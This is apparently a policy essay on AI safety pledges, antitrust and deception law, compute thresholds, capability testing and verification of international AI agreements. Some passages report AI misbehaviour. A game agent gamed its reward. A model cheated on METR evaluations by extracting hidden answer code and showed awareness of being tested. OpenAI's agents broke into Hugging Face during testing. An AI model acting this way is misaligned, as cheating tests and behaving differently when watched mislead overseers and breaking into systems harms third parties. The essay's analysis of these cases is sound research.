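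They nevertheless came to accept the change, which they had disliked at first, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but if the old promise had little chance of surviving its first serious test, the years when keeping it required no sacrifice were not evidence that the company would keep it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks are above the threshold, although a company that sets its own thresholds can usually avoid a formal breach.

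### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of large, first-rate research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them, and delay until it can. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

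None of this obliges Anthropic to wait in a close race against even one careless rival, which is when the temptation to skip a safeguard is greatest. Suppose only two companies are racing, and each promises to match the other's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are good. If both are careful, each must remain so. If both are careless, they have still kept their promises, since neither has any evidence of care to match. The promise can preserve a good situation but can't create one. With ten companies, a single careless one releases the other nine from their promises, as does a careful one that is too secretive to prove it.

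One company has to go first, and it then has to convince its rivals that it is safe. If it can't show this, it gets nothing from rivals who have promised to reciprocate. This is why Anthropic's appendix stresses "legible demonstrations" of safety. The need for proof also gives companies a selfish reason to let auditors in.

Companies do sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But that pause followed a real attack and public embarrassment, while the old Anthropic policy was meant to work before anything went wrong.

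### When a broken promise becomes deception

American law offers one way to hold companies to voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The agency treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

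The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary schemes before. For about two decades, American companies could choose to certify that they followed European privacy principles, and the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. A company could likewise face a case if it told customers that an independent auditor checks its models when no auditor does. The risk is much lower for a company that calls its controls "robust", because that claim is hard to disprove. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim on a product page than for a text signed at the White House.

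The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported the next day that the agency had not announced any violation. According to Engadget, it later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing material. Eight states also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. The request for marketing material suggests that investigators are comparing the companies' claims with their conduct, but the FTC has not publicly accused anyone of breaking a joint pledge. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

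Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, or to withdraw a precise one openly before breaking it. Anthropic hasn't said this is why it rewrote its policy, but goals that it explicitly declines to call commitments would be harder to use against it than the old promise to pause.

### When a joint promise becomes a cartel

AI companies that can't trust each other's separate promises could sign a contract, but US antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that judges could see an agreement to slow the development of AI as a limit on output. If they condemned it automatically, a safety motive would probably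 not be a defense.

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, supposedly because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The justices rejected this safety argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since the engineers' rule raised their fees directly, while delaying an AI model costs its maker money, but customers lose something in both cases. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their leaders' public calls for a slower pace. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of a similar opinion are weak evidence of one.

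The wording of an agreement between companies matters a lot. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down when they could have talked about common safety protocols. By contrast, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law should protect such agreements.

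Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. "Moat-digging" is the phrase of the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who suspects the companies of wanting protection from new competitors. Former officials appointed by President Biden were also sceptical. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concrete concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that Woodward alluded to a 2014 government statement assuring companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement for AI would make it legally safer to share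 warnings about dangerous behaviour, but it might not cover an agreement on when to release a model.

The four joint pledges avoid most of the antitrust risk because they require little coordination between companies. At Seoul each company promised to set its own thresholds, and under the Accord each hires its own auditor. An agreement that required every company to stop at the same threshold would do more for safety, but it would also look much more like a cartel.

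But companies that agree to do no more than the minimum can get into legal trouble too. The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about a billion dollars that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former Justice Department official, sees a similar danger for AI companies that jointly decide to hold back safety measures. A thin agreement like the Accord could be illegal if its signatories ever treat their common standards as a ceiling.

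## Which promises about AI can be measured?

Google and the British parliamentarians who accused it of breaking its Seoul pledge disagreed about what the pledge required, so more evidence would not have settled the argument.

A promise is measurable if observers with the same evidence would agree on whether someone has kept it. Verification is the separate problem of getting that evidence. A cap on the number of chips in a secret data centre is measurable but hard to verify. A promise to "use AI responsibly" is not measurable even if a company opens all its files.

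### Four kinds of term

An agreement on AI can set terms for inputs, procedures, capabilities or qualities.

| Kind of term | What it covers | Example | What observers would argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Chips, electricity or training compute | No training run above 10^26 FLOP | Which operations count |
| Procedure | Steps that a developer or government takes | Evaluate every frontier model before release | Whether a cursory test is enough |
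| Capability | What a model can do | Release no model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | Which test would show this |
| Quality | What a system is like | Keep AI safe, aligned (pursuing what its developers intend) or under human control | What the words mean |

The terms of an AI agreement that are easiest to measure tend to be the least directly related to what people worry about. The amount of computation used to train a model is relatively easy to measure, for example, but people fear that the model will help terrorists or escape its operators' control, and a huge training run is only a sign that it might.

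Lawyers know this trade-off well. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", but some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others dangerously at 40.

### One promise in three versions

Suppose the United States and China want to prevent a powerful model from doing serious harm that nobody can stop. They could promise to keep humans in control, to evaluate every frontier model before release, or to ban training runs above a stated FLOP count.

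A promise to "keep humans in control" describes the concern directly and covers models of every size, but a breach would be almost impossible to prove unless a weapon fired with no operator. An officer who has six seconds to approve each target is in control on some readings and not on others. Negotiators could require a named officer to spend at least a minute on each target, and the system's logs would then show any breach. But an officer could meet that requirement without understanding the machine's recommendation or feeling free to reject it.

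"Evaluate every frontier model before release" is easier to judge. If a company releases a model and can't produce an earlier test report, it has broken its promise. The parties would still have to define "frontier", "evaluate" and "release". The Center for Data Innovation notes that EU law defines the most capable models by comparison with the most advanced ones rather than by a fixed figure. A company could therefore argue that its model had fallen behind. There is also no official European standard for what a proper evaluation involves. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models.

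The promise also doesn't cover what happens before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the break-in. A company could also find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the promise. Still, the promise would give governments information they might otherwise lack, which they could use to set limits later.

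Procedures can also support other kinds of term. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate with checks as a violation. A government that turned inspectors away would then obviously breach the agreement, even if nobody learned what it was hiding.

A promise of "no training run above a stated FLOP count" comes closest to a speed limit, because the evidence of a breach is one number exceeding another. It does not cover how skilfully a developer trains a model or what people do with the model afterwards. It would restrict the largest projects, whether or not they were dangerous, and would not restrict a dangerous model trained with compute just below the limit.

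A measurable limit can still be hard to agree on. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

### How to count operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

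training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

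Meta used 16,384 chips, each of which could perform about 10^15 operations a second. An outsider who knew that a cluster of this size had run for 60 days could calculate a theoretical maximum of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data and typically run at 20 to 60 percent of their maximum, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.1 × 10^25. If the limit were 3 × 10^25, the outsider couldn't tell whether the company had broken it, though the company could tell from its own logs.

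It is harder to agree on which operations to count. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments that don't feed into the final model, and the compute one model uses to write training data for another, although the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. The total is 10^26 FLOP if the parties add up the ten runs, but 10^25 if they count only the largest, as Erben and colleagues recommend for practical reasons. Erben and colleagues concede that a company could exploit this rule to hide compute.

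Developers also modify existing models, often ones that other companies trained. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A treaty with a FLOP limit would need many such rules, because without them each government could count compute in whatever way gave its own companies the lowest total.

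### When the number stops tracking the danger

A measurable term is usually a proxy, something that negotiators can count in place of what they care about. LawAI calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't work. The phrase comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game, so they rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle through the same bonuses, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

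Laws fail in similar ways, by covering too much or too little. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit. The missile complied with the agreement's wording and could have evaded American early-warning radars. The two governments explicitly banned such missiles in SALT II.

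After the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its products to fall outside the rule and sold them there. The department extended the restrictions to the modified chips a year later. It could do this alone, whereas a government that wanted to close a loophole in a treaty would usually need the consent of the rival using it.

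Developers would have similar opportunities to get around a FLOP limit. They can improve a finished model with a little extra training on examples of better and worse answers. In one case that Erben and colleagues describe, this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training run. The model's average score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but such methods can improve particular skills much more. Developers can also let a model work longer on each answer, which uses no training compute. Another objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one in a laboratory. Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability, even if nobody is trying to evade the limit.

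In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) called compute the most suitable measure then available because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. In the 2025 study, Heim and his co-authors still consider compute the best proxy before deployment but say that its link with capability has weakened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers instead of individual models. This would remove the incentive to split a model into smaller ones, but lawmakers would have to decide who counts as a large developer.

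### The threshold in EU law

The best-known compute threshold is in the AI Act. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

Developers may legally cross the threshold. It works as a trigger clause, a term that imposes a duty only once a stated event occurs or a threshold is reached. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this may be before training ends.

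The Act has a remedy for each way the proxy can fail. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to prove to the Commission that the model isn't especially capable. The Commission can also designate a very capable model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself, though governments have their own reasons for wanting it higher or lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies.

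All this depends on an authority that can overrule a company. No authority can overrule the United States or China, and neither would let the other decide which of its models were dangerous. A crude numerical threshold also does less harm when it triggers testing than when it bans a model. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork in the first case but loses the model in the second. The developer and its government would therefore fight much harder over the count under a ban.

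### Measuring what a model can do

Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by limiting capability directly, but even specialists can disagree widely about what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

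The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, and even the lowest has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

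Suppose a treaty required international supervision of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. Each side could defend its choice of method in good faith. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but its ability to get around restrictions would presumably worry the treaty's drafters even more. By contrast, a promise to have the model evaluated would have been kept, even though the evaluation produced no reliable number.

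The treaty could specify the tasks and the scoring, but developers could then train their models for that test. One of the studies in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes deriving a measure of capability from a varied set of existing tests. This measure should be harder to manipulate, but it would compare models with each other and wouldn't show whether any of them was dangerous.

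Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a low score on a test of dangerous biology knowledge is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't help someone make a weapon, but one that can answer them still might not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Righetti therefore suggests tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil's treaty proposal would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. When the evidence is unclear, a developer would have to wait under this rule, but could go ahead if governments had to prove danger.

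A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody designed them to. In 2025, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this recognition in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation and showed substantial awareness of its situation, but METR did not report that this had changed the results. It warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A treaty that limited the number of incidents in testing could reward models for avoiding detection.

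Companies can use capability terms in their own safety frameworks because they judge the results themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cyber and biological risks but not for AI self-improvement. A rival government would have little reason to accept OpenAI's judgement.

### Is vague wording worth having?

Diplomats often defend vague wording as necessary to get rivals to sign, and sometimes they are right. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan was part of China without endorsing or challenging it. Neither government had to give up its claim, and they could begin to repair their relations. The wording worked because both preferred to leave the question open.

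The ambiguity in SALT I, from the same year, was less successful. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides couldn't agree on how large a heavy missile was. The United States issued its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. When the Soviet Union replaced one of its light missiles with a much larger one, American critics accused it of cheating, although it hadn't broken the text. The vague wording had helped the two governments sign, but it left the Soviet Union free to build the larger missile and the United States feeling deceived. SALT II later defined a heavy missile by weight.

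Vague rules can work well when someone has the authority to interpret them. American courts have spent more than a century deciding what the Sherman Act forbids. A broad rule also leaves fewer loopholes than a precise one. "Drive safely" covers a reckless driver who stays below the speed limit, provided that someone else judges whether the driving was safe. Without a court, the parties can settle some disputes about what a rule means at regular meetings, as the American and Soviet navies did, if both sides want to settle them.

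A vague promise does the least harm when neither side gains much by exploiting the vagueness. This is probably true of Biden and Xi's promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, since neither government seems to want software to make that decision. It isn't true of a promise to keep humans "involved" in conventional targeting, because each military wants to act faster than the other.

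## How does fast progress change what an agreement demands?

The faster training compute would otherwise grow, the more a cap on it demands of the parties. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more compute than the largest run so far. The agreement would look thin at signing because no company would have to change anything, but within a year or two it could be very demanding if companies would otherwise have used much more compute.

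A promise to follow a fixed procedure, such as running a named set of tests, also starts out thin if companies already run those tests. But it becomes less useful as models grow too capable for the tests and cause harm at stages the procedure doesn't cover.

### A freeze that deepens by itself

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research organisation updated in November. If the largest run would grow by a factor of *g* each year and the cap stays at its starting level, then after *t* years the cap is below the trend by a share of

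1 − 1/gᵗ.

With *g* at 5, the cap requires 80 percent less compute than the trend after one year and 96 percent less after two. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 silos a year, the SALT I freeze would have held its silo count about 38 percent below trend after five years. A freeze on training compute would put compute that far below its trend in less than four months.

Negotiators could leave room for growth by setting the cap at ten times the largest run. The cap would then require nothing for about 17 months, which is how long compute takes to grow tenfold. It would be 60 percent below the trend after two years and 92 percent below it after three.

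These figures depend on the growth rate, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Freeze: below trend after one year | Freeze: below trend after two years | When a cap ten times higher starts to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 30 months |
| 4-fold | 75% | 94% | 20 months |
| 5-fold | 80% | 96% | 17 months |
| 6-fold | 83% | 97% | 15 months |

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for past growth. Future growth could be slower. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the largest runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. If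 runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers used more chips instead. Even at the slowest rate in the table, though, a freeze would within two years hold training runs far below the size they would otherwise have reached.

The largest runs also don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. A freeze at the size of the largest run would have left their developers some room to use more compute. Epoch expected these developers to return to larger runs once they worked out how to scale their newer training methods.

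Negotiators may not know the size of the largest training run. The largest that Epoch lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if the trend in training compute has continued since then, the largest run is now about ten times that size. A cap that negotiators believe is ten times the largest run could therefore freeze runs at their current size.

A freeze also needs stronger enforcement as it deepens. In the tariff example of Downs and colleagues, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as a treaty gets deeper. A freeze on compute would deepen without any new negotiation, so penalties that were adequate at signing could be too weak two years later. A government could also sign a generous cap without giving anything up if it planned to leave before the cap started to bind.

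### The same compute does more each year

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run at the cap two years from now would match a run with nine times as much compute today. To hold the capability of the largest model roughly constant, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year.

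The freeze would still slow progress a lot. If compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, then after two years the largest run would do 225 times as much work without the cap and nine times as much with it. But the parties would be giving up more compute every year while the danger they wanted to contain kept growing.

Other estimates of efficiency are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then related a model's score *C* to its training compute *F*:

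C = k log F + b.

Here *k* is how much the score gains from extra compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. Among frontier models *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. After two years at that rate, a training run at the cap would reach a score that originally required about 36 times as much compute.

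The result is very sensitive to *k*. Taken separately, the three Llama families gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of estimates is from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Over two years, that compounds to between 1 and 2,500 times the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of two to six a year, or 4 to 36 over two years.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, after two years, a training run at the cap would achieve what had previously required 256 to 3,600 times as much compute. But the estimate applies to matching a capability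 that someone has already reached, which is probably easier than advancing the frontier under a cap, because followers can copy known methods and learn from existing models.

Efficiency might also improve more slowly under a cap because developers would get little from ideas whose benefits depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The size of such gains depends on scale, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise notes that some advances help only in large runs.

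On the other hand, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks despite probably using less training compute. OpenAI used newer methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Epoch estimates that these methods let developers cut the compute for initial training about tenfold without losing performance, a larger saving than two years of progress at the threefold rate would bring. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training matched what had previously taken $200 million of initial training and the same amount of post-training.

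Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast models would improve if training compute stayed fixed. On their scale, frontier models gain about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With fixed compute, they would still gain about 0.3 points a year. A 0.55-point gain would take a little under two years instead of one, though the uncertainty ranges from about 13 months to more than five years. These estimates come from a period when companies could run as many experiments as they could afford. A cap on the largest training run would not restrict most of that research. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

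A fixed capability also gets cheaper as chips improve. AI chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a given model about twentyfold in two years, for example from $200 million to $10 million. An agreement that began with two governments and a handful of companies would soon have to cover many more developers, some in countries that had never signed.

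### Tests that stop telling models apart

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can become useless. When Epoch introduced the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch had by then corrected the problem set and reduced it to 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for such a large rise.

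Ho and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's capability *C* and its score on a test of difficulty *D* with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is how steeply the score rises. Suppose α is 5 and models improve by 0.55 a year. A model one year short of the test's difficulty scores about 6 percent, a model that matches it scores 50 percent, and a model one year beyond it scores 94 percent. After another year of equal progress the score is 99.6 percent. The test separates the first three models clearly but hardly distinguishes the last two.

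Tests for dangerous skills have the same problem as FrontierMath, though no safety pledge relies on FrontierMath itself. Anthropic's models, for example, have become too capable for its quick tests of biological knowledge. A company that had promised to keep running such tests could easily comply, but governments would learn less from the results each year.

The parties could instead promise to use the best tests available, but they would have to agree on which tests were best. A combined score like that of Ho and colleagues stays useful for longer because new tests can replace old ones. Their method might also warn governments that progress was speeding up. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations with no acceleration, far too often for an agreement that imposed new duties after every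 alarm.

### Harm that comes before release

When the White House commitments were drafted in 2023, people mostly worried about what the public would do with a finished model, so a promise to test before release made sense. A model under test could do little harm by itself then, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI (2026) described the break-in as a "security incident during model evaluation". Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that several models were running with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the activity. A pledge to test every model before release wouldn't have applied to that model. OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities, as such pledges require, and the tests caused the harm.

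The danger also developed quickly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that reports on its risks every three to six months, as Anthropic has promised to do, could see similar behaviour emerge and lead to a break-in between two reports.

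The Seoul commitments cover development as well as release, although each company sets its own thresholds. The White House Accord, which six companies signed two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, requires controls to prevent models from hacking other systems. It responds to a danger that had already caused harm, and the next danger may arise at another stage.

### Negotiating more slowly than the technology changes

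The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, handed the work to a drafting committee in 2022 and adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, according to its *Artificial intelligence*. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Four more signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, because the EU isn't one. Even if all four ratified before the end of December, the convention could not take effect until April 2027.

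At Epoch's rate, training compute would grow about a hundredfold between the convention's adoption and that date. If the drafters had capped training compute at ten times the largest run of May 2024, the trend would have crossed the cap in October 2025, seven months before anyone ratified. FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared and became saturated while the convention awaited ratifications, so a treaty that named it as a test would have been out of date before it took effect.

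The convention avoids this problem because its duties are general and it sets no compute limit. Drafters who expect a long wait have good reason to write this way, but companies and governments can more easily fit such a text to what they already do.

Governments can move faster. The Montreal Protocol took effect a little over 15 months after they signed it, but frontier training compute would grow eightfold in that time. The United States and China agreed on their dialogue and incident channel much more quickly, with no treaty to ratify and far less to settle. An agreement with numerical limits would need a way to update them without another round of ratification.

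### What a temporary lead is worth

Fast progress can also make retaliation less effective. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can withstand a temptation *t* of up to 20 times *c*, the yearly benefit of cooperation, if the discount factor *d* is 0.95. But this assumes that the cheater keeps no advantage once the other side finds out. Suppose that its head start is still worth *a* every year after the agreement collapses. Complying is then at least as good as cheating only if

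t ≤ (c − da)/(1 − d).

If the head start is worth half as much each year as cooperation was, the largest temptation the agreement can withstand falls from 20 times *c* to 10.5. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, the limit falls to 2.9. But if the head start is worth half as much and lasts only two years, the limit is still about 19, so the limit depends heavily on how long a lead lasts.

So far, leads in AI have been short. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading companies are probably a few months apart, and Epoch finds that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year. But these companies compete openly, and each can study its rivals' products. A secret project would give others less to copy, and a government that had kept to the cap might lack the hardware to catch up, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch.

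A lead might also last longer if AI systems took over AI research and helped build their successors. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this possibility, but reports that its results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement. Even a small chance of a permanent lead could weaken an agreement. If governments think there is a 10 percent chance each year that retaliation will become impossible, the effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and the limit falls from 20 to about 7. At 30 percent, the limit is about 3.

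Fast progress can also make cooperation more valuable. If both governments believe that a race could end in disaster for everyone, each year of mutual restraint is worth more to them, so *c* rises along with *t*. The threat of retaliation deters a government least when it believes that its lead would last and that it could control the technology safely without its rival's cooperation.

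## What can be verified, and how soon would cheating be found?

Patient governments can sustain an agreement even if a year of cheating is worth 20 times as much as a year of cooperation, but only if each would discover the other's cheating within a year. If discovery takes longer, the cheater can repeat its gain before anyone retaliates.

Suppose that cheating goes unseen for *L* years. The cheater receives *t* in each of those years and nothing afterwards, which is worth

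t + dt + … + dᴸ⁻¹t = t(1 − dᴸ)/(1 − d).

A government that complies still receives c/(1 − d). Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

t/c ≤ 1/(1 − dᴸ).

The table shows how fast this limit falls when *d* is 0.95. The last column shows roughly the deepest tariff cut that would hold, if discovery within one year allows a cut of 100. It uses an example from Downs and colleagues in which each further cut makes cheating more tempting.

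| Years before discovery | Largest temptation the agreement can withstand | Deepest cut that would hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times the yearly benefit | 100 |
| 2 | 10.3 times | 49 |
| 4 | 5.4 times | 23 |
| 12 | 2.2 times | 6 |

A demanding rule gives each side a lot to gain by breaking it in secret. If discovery is slow, the cheater enjoys that gain for years and punishment is too distant to deter much, so only rules that hardly anyone wants to break will survive. Western governments had no proof of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme for some fifteen years. With a delay that long, an agreement can hold only if the gain from cheating is less than twice its yearly benefit, which is a very low limit for a total ban on weapons that one side badly wanted.

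Late discovery is even more damaging to a limit on AI training. The formula assumes that the gain arrives evenly, but a secret training run yields little until the model is finished. Inspectors who find the run a month before it ends may deny the cheater any gain, but two months later the cheater would have a finished model that it can copy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a regime that detects a run so late "provides information, not a warning". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise calls for detection before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Frontier training runs last months, so checks that were fast enough for missile silos may be too slow to find a run before it ends.

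### Six layers of checks

To verify a rule on AI development, inspectors have to check whether a state's declared work is what the state claims and obeys the rules, and whether the state is doing other work that it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check this, which they call layers. The layers cover only large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

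| Layer | What it observes | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | How a developer made a model and whether it passed agreed tests | Early versions exist but are probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
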